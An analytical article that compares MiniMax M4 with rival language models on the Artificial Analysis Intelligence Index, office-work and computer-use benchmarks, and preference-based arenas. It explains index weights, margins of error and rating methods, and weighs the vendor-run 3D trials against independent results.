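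SandBase, which sells access to M4, ran more than 3,100 of its own tasks and put M4 in the same class as Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon for coding. The FrontierCode result deserves more weight for work on existing repositories. M4 trailed Opus 5.5 by 14 points over 132 tasks, a gap that would be unlikely if the two models were in the same class.

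## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, reasoning and knowledge

M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro tie at 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into a single score from 0 to 100 using weights chosen by Artificial Analysis. Which model is better overall depends on how much each benchmark counts, since M4 beats Kimi on one coding benchmark and loses to it on another.

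Developers and corporate buyers follow these rankings closely, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so a developer can't raise its score by choosing a favourable harness. Some of the firm's investors have interests in AI. One is the AI researcher Andrew Ng, as his company DeepLearning.AI disclosed in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. That is a much weaker conflict of interest than a developer has when it tests its own model.

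### How nine tests become one number

The weights below are Artificial Analysis's weights for version 5.0.1 of the index. M4's score comes from version 5.0.2, which has the same nine tests but uses a newer release of Terminal-Bench. The calculations in this section assume that the weights stayed the same.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
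| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out routine work across office apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Change real software projects | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Work in a command-line terminal | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do research tasks in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
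| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research problems in physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without making them up | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

To get the total, Artificial Analysis multiplies each percentage score by its weight and adds up the results. AA-Briefcase produces a rating instead of a percentage, so the firm subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. The firm fixes each model's figure when it adds the model to the index, so the total doesn't change as newer models are rated.

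Raschka (2026) calculates in *AA Intelligence Index* that Mistral Large 4, an open-weights model from France, scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge on version 5.0. Each category counts for a quarter, so the total should be 26.05, and the official figure is 26.0. The calculated and official totals don't always agree this closely, because of rounding and the fixed AA-Briefcase figure.

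Agent tasks make up 60% of the index, plain question-and-answer tests make up 30%, and CritPt, an exam in which the model can run code, makes up the other 10%. This mix should suit M4, since MiniMax trained it heavily on practical work. The tests are mostly in English, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately, so the total score is a poor guide to how well M4 works in Chinese.

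The weights also make some tasks count far more than others. One Terminal-Bench-Science task is worth 0.21 index points, as much as 21 questions on HLE-Diamond. Excluding AA-Briefcase, most of the random error in the total therefore comes from the four tests with the fewest tasks. For the eight tests with percentage scores, the standard-error formula gives the total a standard error of 0.8 to 1.5 points, assuming a score of about 50% wherever M4's result isn't known. The 95% margin of error for the gap between two models is then roughly 2 to 4 points.

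### M4's total beside its rivals'

| Model | Intelligence Index | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 5.0 series |
| MiniMax M4 | 47 | 5.0.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 5.0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44 | 5.0 series |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 5.0 |

快科技 reports the Opus 5.5 score, and IT之家 reports that Kimi's score was measured at its highest reasoning effort. M4 trails Opus 5.5 by 12 points, about three times the larger margin of error, so Opus 5.5 is almost certainly better on this mix of tasks.

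On this index, MiniMax reached in December roughly the level that the best US model had reached in July. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it as the most capable model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* now gives its score at the max setting as 44, three points below M4. The difference could be due to chance, but M4 is at least close to Opus 5.

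Only totals from the same version of the index are comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 in July and Kimi scored 55 in October. Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones, so M4's score of 47 in December doesn't mean M4 did worse than Kimi.

The press reports of M4's score give no totals for Gemini 4, GPT-6.2, Qwen4 Max or GLM-5.4. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The leaders therefore score about 58 or 59, so no Gemini or GPT model is likely to be far above Opus 5.5. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that Kimi also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the October version of the index. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so this doesn't show that M4 or Kimi is ahead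 of OpenAI now.

The only evidence for the other two Chinese models, Qwen4 Max and GLM-5.4, is a 快科技 headline calling M4 the top Chinese model. If the headline refers to the index, both score 47 or less, and M4 and Kimi share first place among Chinese models.

### How M4 and Kimi reach the same total

The two coding tests show how different strengths can cancel out.

| Test | Weight | M4's score | Points for M4 | Kimi's score | Points for Kimi |
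|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 15% | 33 | 4.95 | 25 | 3.75 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 10% | 56 | 5.60 | 68 | 6.80 |
| Both | 25% | – | 10.55 | – | 10.55 |

M4 gains 1.2 points over Kimi on FrontierCode and loses 1.2 on Terminal-Bench, so coding contributes the same amount to both totals. The tie is partly a result of the weights, because Kimi would lead by half a point if the two tests were each weighted at 12.5%.

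M4 and Kimi also have equal totals, so each must get about 36 points from the other seven tests. They may have quite different strengths on those tests too.

### HLE-Diamond: expert questions

HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, created the original with more than 1,000 contributors. It has 2,500 questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, they were meant to be "Google-proof", so that a model couldn't answer them just by looking something up. HLE-Diamond has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge.

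The model answers each question once, without tools, and must include an explanation and a confidence level. GPT-5.6 Luna compares the answer with the reference answer. Confidence doesn't affect the score, so guessing carries no penalty. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include an image. Models that can't accept images receive only the text of these questions, but Artificial Analysis still scores them on all 1,000. M4 accepts images, so it doesn't have this disadvantage.

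With so many questions, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is only about three points either way. But the questions are public, so a model may have been trained on some of them. A ten-point lead on HLE-Diamond adds only one point to the index.

### CritPt v2: research physics

CritPt v2 has 70 problems of the kind that come up in physics research. The model can run code in a sandbox without internet access. Its answer is a number, a formula or a short program, so marking is much less subjective than for an essay. The benchmark's own server checks the answer. Each model attempts every problem five times, and its score is the average.

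The index uses only the 40 hardest problems. Artificial Analysis dropped the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. This makes scores look much lower. A model that solves those 30 and 10 of the remaining 40 gets 57% on the full test but 25% on the hard subset, so readers need to know which version a published score refers to.

This test has only 40 problems, each worth 2.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for a score near 50% could be as large as 15 points, so small gaps between models mean little.

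### AA-Omniscience: facts and wrong answers

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The questions are private, and Artificial Analysis removed the 600 it had published from an earlier version. Unlike on HLE-Diamond, a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

The benchmark's own net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero when the model declines to answer. The Intelligence Index uses two other figures instead. One is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, with a weight of 10%. The other, with a weight of 5%, is one minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right:

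hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Suppose two models each answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly, which earns each of them five index points for accuracy. The first guesses wrong on the other 50, so its hallucination rate is 100% and it earns no points for avoiding hallucination. The second gets ten wrong and declines to answer 40, so its rate is 20% and it earns four points. That four-point difference is a third of the gap between M4 and Opus 5.5.

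Guessing can still raise a score, but the second model would gain on average from answering one more question only if its chance of being right was above about 56%. A model that can identify its uncertain answers therefore has an advantage, though a very cautious model would lose accuracy.

A top model can do badly on this measure. The Decoder reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, because it tends to answer even when unsure. On the current index, that rate would earn 2.5 of the five available points.

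### What M4's total implies about its exam scores

IT之家 gives M4's scores on the two coding tests and Terminal-Bench-Science, but not on the three exams. MiniMax's frontier claim for M4 covers "domain knowledge", but none of the published scores that Chinese reports highlight are from a reasoning or knowledge exam.

The three known scores contribute 17 points to M4's total, so the other six tests must contribute about 30. Those six carry 60% of the weight, so M4 averages about 50% on them. If its average for knowledge work is between 40% and 60%, its average on the three exams is between 43% and 57%. M4 could still have done very well on one exam and poorly on another.

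The same approach suggests that Opus 5.5 is ahead on exams too. Its 13.9-point lead on FrontierCode accounts for only 2.1 of the 12 index points between the models. If M4 matched it on all three exams, Opus 5.5 would need an average lead of about 20 points on the remaining tests to explain the rest. That is possible, but it would be a bigger lead than the one on FrontierCode. It is more likely that M4 trails by a moderate amount on most of the index, including at least one of the exams. (This assumes that the published FrontierCode score for Opus 5.5 is the one used in the index.)

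### Why M4 is both 41st and 12th

Artificial Analysis's MiniMax-M4 page ranks M4 41st out of 99 on the index, while Huxiu's MiniMax M4 article ranks it 12th. Both rankings use a score of 47 but count different things.

The first rank covers M4's price class, which is all models that cost more than $1 per million tokens, with open or closed weights. Artificial Analysis calculates the price by assuming three input tokens for every output token, which puts M4 at about $1.38. This is just enough to place M4 in the top price class, where it is ranked against models that cost many times as much. Artificial Analysis counts 259 models in this class, so the 99 are presumably those with a current index score.

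Huxiu doesn't explain its count, but it can't be counting every entry, because about 40 entries rank above M4 in M4's price class alone. It probably counted each model once, or counted positions in a chart of selected models, such as the main chart on M4's page, which shows 30 of 777 entries.

Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning effort setting of a model as a separate entry, which could explain most of the difference. Claude Opus 5 has five entries, though only the one for the max setting has a current total. If the eleven models that Huxiu places above M4 each had three or four settings with scores, they would fill about 40 places.

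M4's 12th place better shows how many rival models are ahead of it. Its 41st place is more useful for choosing among particular models and settings at that price, but it overstates how far behind M4 is.

### First among open models

Artificial Analysis's current list still marks M4 as proprietary, although Huxiu ranks it joint first with Kimi among open models and 快科技 calls it the top open model. M4 also does not yet offer the main practical benefits of an open model, which are that people can run it on their own computers and retrain it.

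In October, Artificial Analysis also listed Kimi as proprietary. Franzen wrote that it would almost certainly become the top open-weights model once Moonshot released the weights, which the company had promised for 4 November. By 4 December, EconoTimes was describing Kimi as an open-weight model, so Kimi has the stronger claim to first place among models whose weights are already available.

In June, Artificial Analysis called M3, MiniMax's previous model, the leading open-weights model "once the weights are released". Headlines giving M4 the same title omit that condition. They would be accurate if they included it and said "joint leading" instead of "leading".

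When MiniMax releases the weights, Artificial Analysis should move M4 to its class for open models with more than 150 billion parameters. M4 could then go from 41st to joint first. MiniMax restricted commercial use of M2.7, an earlier model, and Artificial Analysis labels models with such limits separately. A company that wants to build a product on M4 would need to check the licence before relying on the model's rank.

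MiniMax is still running safety evaluations, and if it changes M4 because of them, the 47 that Artificial Analysis measured may not apply to the released model. Huxiu has heard that several other companies have postponed their next models to January, so if MiniMax takes more than a few weeks to release the weights, M4 could face a stronger open rival by then.

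## Documents, office work and computer use

Three tests of office work, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, make up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis must have run M4 on all three to calculate its total of 47, but IT之家 gives separate scores only for the coding and science tests. The direct evidence on M4's office work therefore comes from early hands-on trials. The rivals' scores on the three tests are the level M4 would have to match.

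### AA-Briefcase: long business projects

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists data science, product management and corporate strategy among the fields. The projects come with thousands of source files, including Slack messages, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. Some requirements appear only in these files, so the model has to find them.

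The model can run code but has no internet access and can't ask questions. It has up to 500 turns to produce finished files, such as spreadsheets, slide decks or memos. It does each task separately, and later tasks may include standard versions of the earlier work, so one early mistake doesn't ruin a whole project. This makes the test fairer but also more forgiving than a real job.

Graders check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. They also compare it with another model's submission for the same task and judge which has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Artificial Analysis combines the results into a rating on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 1,000.

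The graders are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Artificial Analysis, when they check the requirements they are given the submitted files but not the sources those files cite. They can therefore check whether a citation is specific but not whether it is accurate. A grader might also give higher scores to models from its own company, though that is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, since no OpenAI model is in the top 15.

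These ratings date from just before Artificial Analysis released M4's results:

| Model | Effort setting | AA-Briefcase rating | Points toward the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 1796 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | xhigh | 1697 | 9.0 |
| Qwen4 Max | – | 1685 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | 1681 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 1672 | 8.8 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. Opus 5.5 at max leads Kimi by 124 points, which means it would win about 67% of comparisons by the usual formula. The real share would be somewhat lower, because Artificial Analysis's calculation allows for graders who sometimes pick the worse submission.

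Reasoning effort matters about as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5 scores 115 points higher at max effort than at high effort, which is more than its lead over Neon. At high effort, it scores about the same as the two Chinese models.

The lowest rating in the top 15 is 1653. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon aren't on the list. GPT-6.2 Astra probably scored below 1653, since Artificial Analysis had already tested it on Terminal-Bench.

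M4's index total is a poor guide to its AA-Briefcase rating, because 100 points on AA-Briefcase add only 0.75 points to the index. M4 could be 200 points behind Kimi on AA-Briefcase and make up the difference on the index by scoring 15 points higher on HLE-Diamond.

A model can also have a high rating and still do poor work, because the rating only compares it with other models. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Newer models have higher ratings, but a person would probably still need to check their work.

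### AutomationBench-AA: routine work across apps

Zapier, a company whose software connects office apps, built AutomationBench from patterns in its customers' work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists 47 tools and six business functions: sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR. Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks, with simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

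The model sends requests to the apps through their APIs, without seeing their screens, and has a limit of 50 turns. According to *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), one task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The model has to work out which requests each app accepts, follow a policy document and enter the right data in each app.

A program then checks the final state of the apps, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. It checks which objectives the agent achieved and whether the agent broke any guardrails. If the task is to refund a customer, for example, recording the refund could be an objective and leaving other customers' accounts alone could be a guardrail. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise its score is the share of objectives it achieved.

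This rule rewards caution. A model that achieves 90% of objectives but breaks a guardrail in 30% of tasks scores about 63%, while one that achieves 70% but breaks a guardrail in 5% scores about 67%.

In the first results from Artificial Analysis (2026), released in July, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 42.6% and GPT-5.5 42.1%, while the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 27.8%. GLM-5.2 also broke substantially more guardrails per task than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored about 10 points higher. All these models are older than the ones M4 competes with now, so the gap may have narrowed.

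Finance was the hardest area, with the models achieving about half the share of objectives they did in support and operations. M4's score on the finance tasks would therefore be a good check on MiniMax's claim to be strong in finance and business. The index total can't replace that score, because AutomationBench-AA has a weight of only 5%. Even a 15-point deficit on it would lower M4's total by less than one point.

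### GDP.pdf: questions about long documents

GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, a US company that supplies data for training and testing models. It has 100 tasks in ten professional fields, based on 4,592 pages of PDF documents. The model has to answer a question about the documents in a single response, without tools or web access. Artificial Analysis gives every model the full text of the documents. Models that accept images, including M4, also get pictures of the pages, which help with charts, diagrams and complicated tables.

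Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* includes a question about Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed because it wrongly listed a related genetic condition as a separate subtype.

This rule keeps scores low. Gemini 4 Neon led in late November with 33.4% at high effort. If it had the same independent chance of meeting each criterion, it would need to meet about 92% of them to get that score. Models' failures cluster in the harder tasks, so Neon's actual share may be lower. Most of its answers contained at least one error or omission that a professional might care about.

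Neon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Hydrogen tied for second with 32.8%. Opus 5.5 wasn't in the top three, so it presumably scored no higher than 32.8%. Differences of a point or two mean little with only 100 tasks, but Google's models also did better on another test. On GDP.xlsx, a spreadsheet test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 30.3%. Gemini may be better at reading files exactly, while Opus is better at turning many files into finished work.

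### Early trials of M4's office work

Before M4's release, the magazine 爱范儿 gave it two office tasks. In one, M4 had to turn a fictional manufacturer's quarterly review into a seven-slide presentation for the board. It checked the spreadsheet formulas, opened the finished file to look for problems, and fixed them. The tester found the charts accurate and thought the slides were almost ready to hand in after small changes.

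The other task was to write a report of at least 4,000 Chinese characters on the folding phone market from 2026 to 2028. M4 had to separate phones shipped to shops from phones that buyers had activated, estimate the effect of rising memory prices on production costs, and argue against its own conclusions. The tester liked M4's reasoning and noted that it considered easily missed issues such as resale value and the cost of replacing a screen after the warranty ends. The article doesn't mention checking M4's figures against their sources, so the report could contain serious errors even if it is convincing.

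These tasks resemble AA-Briefcase on a much smaller scale. M4 made the slides from one document, whereas AA-Briefcase spreads the relevant facts over many files. The trial is decent evidence that M4 can write and lay out a business document, but weaker evidence that it can find the right material in a messy project.

爱范儿 judged M4 the best Chinese model for intellectual work but somewhat weaker than Gemini 4, partly on the basis of these tasks. The magazine attributed the difference to Google's store of knowledge. The lead of Gemini models on GDP.pdf and GDP.xlsx fits this judgement, but the AA-Briefcase results fit it less well. Only 12 points separate Neon from Qwen4 Max on AA-Briefcase, which is about the size of the margin of error, and M4 would have to score between them to be both the best Chinese model and weaker than Neon.

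### How computer use works

In computer use, a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, as a person does. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing text or pressing a key. The harness carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process until the model signals that it has finished.

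Computer use is helpful because many programs have no API, or only a limited one. It is also slow and easy to get wrong. The model may misread a small label, click just beside a button or act before a window has finished loading. If a model chooses the right action 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. Good computer use therefore depends heavily on noticing and fixing mistakes.

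None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index measures this skill. AutomationBench-AA uses APIs, and the terminal tests use typed commands.

MiniMax includes computer use in its frontier claim, but the text of its announcement doesn't name a test or give a score for it. The reports by IT之家, 爱范儿 and 钛媒体 don't repeat any scores from MiniMax's results table for computer use or for image or video understanding. No outside tester appears to have published such scores for M4 by 6 December. For now, the claim deserves about as much weight as the chip design claim, apart from any support a single magazine trial adds.

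### The Lightroom trial

爱范儿 asked M4 to edit a batch of photos in Lightroom Classic, Adobe's photo software. Most programs provide the operating system with descriptions of their buttons and menus so that screen readers can read them aloud to blind users, and agents can use the same descriptions. Lightroom Classic provides almost none, so M4 had to rely on the screen image alone.

M4 began by applying Lightroom presets (saved sets of adjustments) to one photo at a time. After a few clumsy rounds, it returned to the photo library and used the quick-editing panel to apply them to many photos at once. The whole job, including export, took 16 minutes. Two weeks earlier, the same tester had given the same number of photos to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from another Chinese company. Without correction from the tester, it edited them one by one and took about 40 minutes.

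M4 was 2.5 times as fast, but that figure would change with the number of photos. Editing twice as many photos one by one takes about twice as long, while editing them together takes hardly any longer. M4 did well to find a better method, which is more interesting than clicking faster. On a second run, it might not find that method, or might find it sooner.

M4 ran in MiniMax's own coding product, and the article doesn't name the harness that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used, so part of the difference may come from the software around the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash isn't one of M4's main rivals, so the trial gives no reason to think that M4 is better at computer use than Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 or even Kimi.

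One success shows that M4 can do the job but not how often it would succeed, as with the browser MiniMax had M4 write. The magazine also chose what to publish from its early access, though it reported M4's clumsy start.

The job also required little judgement about photography. The tester supplied the presets and still does the fine editing, but plans to have M4 learn the tester's style from the finished photos and hopes it can eventually take over that work. M4 saved time on importing and preparing photos, but the trial didn't test whether it can tell a good photo from a bad one.

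### Accepting images and understanding them

Artificial Analysis's page for MiniMax M4 lists images among the model's inputs, which means only that a user can send M4 a picture and get an answer. M4 may still answer wrongly, for example by misreading a number on a chart or confusing two lines on a technical drawing.

M4's index total mostly measures work with text and code, so it is of limited use here. A model that failed every HLE-Diamond question that includes an image would lose at most 2.7 index points. GDP.pdf supplies page images, but it makes up only 5% of the index, and models can answer some of its questions from the text alone.

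Artificial Analysis tests visual ability separately. Its *AI Model Evaluations* includes MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images from 30 academic subjects, and VIALS-AA, which tests the interpretation of scientific images. Each MMMU-Pro question has ten possible answers, so random guessing would score about 10%. In the firm's Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, which is closer to office work, an agent has to read files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, then produce the document that a professional would. Scores on these tests would be much better evidence of M4's visual ability than its list of accepted inputs.

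M4's ability to understand video is even less certain, since Artificial Analysis doesn't list video among the model's inputs. The "video production" in MiniMax's frontier claim is a different skill, because a model could write code that produces a good video and still be unable to follow what happens in a recording.

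## Web pages, games and 3D scenes judged by preference

M4 comes closest to the best US models on work that people judge by looking at it. On Design Arena, where voters compare web pages, it is level with Claude Opus 5.5. In a small comparison of 3D scenes, the judges clearly preferred it to Opus 5.5, though the company that ran the comparison sells access to M4.

### How votes become ratings

Willison's *WebDev Arena* describes an early leaderboard based on voters' preferences between web pages. Voters typed requests, and the site ran the code written by two randomly chosen models. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, the site showed pages with errors as well as working ones.

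Code Arena, run by Arena (formerly LMArena), is the successor to that leaderboard. Models now work as agents, using tools and editing files over many steps, and voters can watch the app being built. Voters judge functionality, usability and fidelity (how closely the result matches the request), according to Briefly's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance*.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons, to convert the votes into one rating for each AI model. The formula introduced earlier uses the gap between two ratings, divided by 400, to calculate the expected share of votes.

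The software finds the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result implies a lead of just over 70 points, so A's rating is about 141 points above C's. The formula then predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly. A new model can therefore get a rating relative to dozens of others after being compared with only some of them.

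The method rates quality on a single scale, but voters' preferences don't always fit one. If voters preferred a flashy page to a plain one, a plain page to a cluttered one, and a cluttered page to a flashy one, no set of ratings could represent all three preferences.

The 400 in the formula is a convention, and a site could use another number, but Code Arena's error margins fit 400. On a 400-point scale, a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents should have a 95% margin of about 680/√n points, which gives 17 points for 1,625 votes and 15 for 2,113. Arena's Code Arena table of 12 February 2026 shows those margins for models with those numbers of votes. A 200-point scale would have produced margins half as large.

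Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also reports that voters in one type of comparison tended to favour the model on the left, a preference unrelated to quality. Arena corrected for this on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Code Arena isn't on that list, but this preference has little effect on ratings if each model appears on both sides about equally often.

### Design Arena

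Design Arena comes from Arcada Labs, a San Francisco start-up that three friends from Harvard founded in 2025. According to Y Combinator's *Design Arena*, the founders built it because language models can pass bar exams but still produce pages with white text on a white background. They wanted a standard for taste, usability and looks.

In the HTML category, which covers web pages, M4 scored 1440 points, five behind Opus 5.5 and three ahead of Gemini 4 Neon, so it should win about half of its votes against each. With gaps this small, M4's expected share of votes against Opus 5.5 would still be 48.6% if Design Arena used a 200-point scale.

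Distinguishing a five-point gap between M4 and Opus 5.5 from a tie would take about 18,500 direct votes between them. Indirect comparisons through other models help, but the result is best read as a three-way tie.

Two models can tie in votes even when voters see clear differences between their pages. Half the voters could strongly prefer M4's style and the other half Opus 5.5's. A company choosing a model for its website would need to know which style its own customers prefer, which it can't learn from the rating.

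### Code Arena and Agent Arena

M4's Code Arena rating of 1725 comes from the WebDev leaderboard, which covers front-end web development. It can't be compared with M4's 1440 on Design Arena, which rates a different pool of models.

SandBase gives M4's rating but not those of the main US rivals. By 19 June 2026, Code Arena had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models. The older ratings below, from Arena's leaderboard for that day, give some idea of how high M4's rating is.

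| Model | Rating | Date | Share of votes M4 should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | 1725 | December | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1654 | June | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 1593 | June | 68% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 1530 | June | 75% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1505 | June | 78% |

M4 is rated 220 points above M3 and 132 above the open model GLM-5.2. The shares are approximate, because ratings shift as Arena adds models and votes. In July, for example, Arena recalculated Fable 5's rating using only votes from 1 July onwards.

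None of these is a current rival. The highest rating on the leaderboard rose from 1567 in February to 1654 in June. If it had kept rising at that pace, it would have reached about 1770 by early December, and M4 would win about 44% of votes against the leader. This extrapolates from only two dates, but it shows M4 could be well ahead of June's best model and still behind today's.

M4's margin of error depends on its number of votes, which the launch reports don't give. In February, models with about 1,600 votes had margins of 16 or 17 points, and those with about 10,000 had margins of 8. If M4 had around 1,600 votes at launch, its true rating was probably between 1708 and 1742. The best-known rivals have had longer to receive votes. Opus 5.5 joined the leaderboard on 23 September, Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October.

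M4 ranks first among open models, which implies that it beats Kimi here if the ranking counts Kimi as open. That ranking also depends on MiniMax's promise to release M4's weights. In June, Arena listed M3 as proprietary.

Huxiu reports that M4 is also the top open model on Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June to rank agents on how real working sessions go, not on votes alone. Its measures include whether the user downloads the finished file, expresses disapproval or asks the agent to try again. They also include how reliably a model uses the command line and how well it follows corrections.

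These signs are harder to get with attractive output alone, because a user who spends an hour with an agent has time to notice that a button doesn't work. But people give the agents different tasks, and some may download a file without noticing a serious mistake in it. M4's first place is useful evidence that users like it for more than how its output looks, but without a score we can't tell how close M4 is to Opus 5.5.

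### SandBase's ten 3D tasks

SandBase compared M4 with Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on ten interactive 3D tasks from its own library of "Skills". A Skill is a set of instructions on what to make, how to make it and how to check it. Each model did every task once from the same instructions. M4 finished all ten and had the highest scores for completeness, visual quality and meeting the requirements.

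Two judges then compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made which. They judged each pair twice, swapping the left and right sides the second time, so a judge who always favoured the left side would give one vote to each model. Each pair of models therefore received four votes per task, or 40 over the ten tasks.

| Comparison | Votes for M4 | Votes for rival | Remaining votes |
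|---|---|---|---|
| M4 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 9 | 7 |
| M4 and Gemini 4 Argon | 18 | 13 | 9 |

The remaining votes were presumably ties.

SandBase describes the judges as "not competing" (不参赛的评委), which suggests that they were AI models, since there would be little reason to say this about human judges. Swapping the order is also a common precaution with AI judges. If they were models, the result reflects two models' judgments, perhaps based on screenshots, and people who tried the scenes might disagree.

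The 24–9 result against Opus 5.5 looks strong at first. If the models were equally good and the 33 decisive votes were independent, a split at least that lopsided would happen only 1.4% of the time. The 18–13 result against Argon is much weaker, because a split at least that lopsided would happen nearly half the time under the same assumptions.

But the votes aren't independent. All four votes on a task concern the same two pieces of work, and two of them come from the same judge looking at the same pair again. If M4 happens to produce an excellent scene, it will probably win all four. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is

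n_eff = 40 / (1 + 3ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between votes on the same task. If ρ is 0, all 40 votes count. At 0.5 they are worth 16 independent votes, and at 1 they are worth ten, one for each task. In that last case, 24–9 is like winning about seven tasks out of ten. Two equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided about 34% of the time.

In "Pendulum Choir", an animation of double pendulums, M4 won all four votes against Opus 5.5 and all four against Argon. Without that task, M4 would still lead Opus 5.5 by 20–9, but would lead Argon by only 14–13. Both comparisons use the same ten M4 scenes, so one lucky scene improves M4's results in both.

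SandBase also has a commercial interest in M4, though it sells access to more than 2,000 other models and APIs as well. It chose the tasks and presents 3D and interactive work as M4's best result from more than 3,100 tasks, so the results it highlights probably flatter M4.

A 24–9 split corresponds to a lead of about 170 rating points, whereas M4 is five points behind Opus 5.5 on Design Arena. M4 may be better at 3D scenes than at ordinary web pages. Some of the difference is probably due to luck and the choice of tasks, so the comparison suggests only that M4 is competitive with Opus 5.5 in 3D, and perhaps better.

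### What reviewers thought

Other early testers liked M4's 3D work. SandBase quotes one who tried it on more than 30 of their own 3D tests and found its lighting, shadows and detail as good as those of Opus 5.5 and Neon. Another blind-ranked three models' scenes of a pelican cycling through space, placing a preview version of M4 first, Neon second and GPT-6.2 Sol third. 智东西's *重回牌桌，手握王炸，MiniMax用M4打了翻身仗* (2026) describes a user's test in which M4 animated a gingerbread man from dough to baked biscuit, while a Claude Opus model produced only lumps of dough.

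People tend to post striking results, and SandBase and 智东西 chose which posts to repeat. The magazine 爱范儿 tested M4 more thoroughly and rated its front-end coding on par with that of GPT-6.2 and Opus 5.5. In one task, M4 had to build a game with a flying taxi in New York, generating the streets entirely in code and combining the physics of driving and vertical take-off. The taxi could land on a skyscraper without sinking into the roof, a common fault in such games. In another game, 50 glass marbles raced down a track and collided with pendulums and pins.

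The magazine also found that M4's human characters looked unfinished, especially their faces. Buildings, trains and marbles have regular shapes that a few formulas can describe, but a convincing face needs many small irregular curves, and viewers quickly notice when one is wrong. The testers wrote their own instructions, but many of their ideas came from popular projects by overseas developers, and M4 may have seen similar projects in training.

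A reviewer writing for Huxiu was less impressed by M4's taste, ranking it well above DeepSeek's Flash model and GPT-6.2 Sol but clearly below Neon and Anthropic's Fable. In a skiing game, M4 did better than Sol but worse than Opus 5.5.

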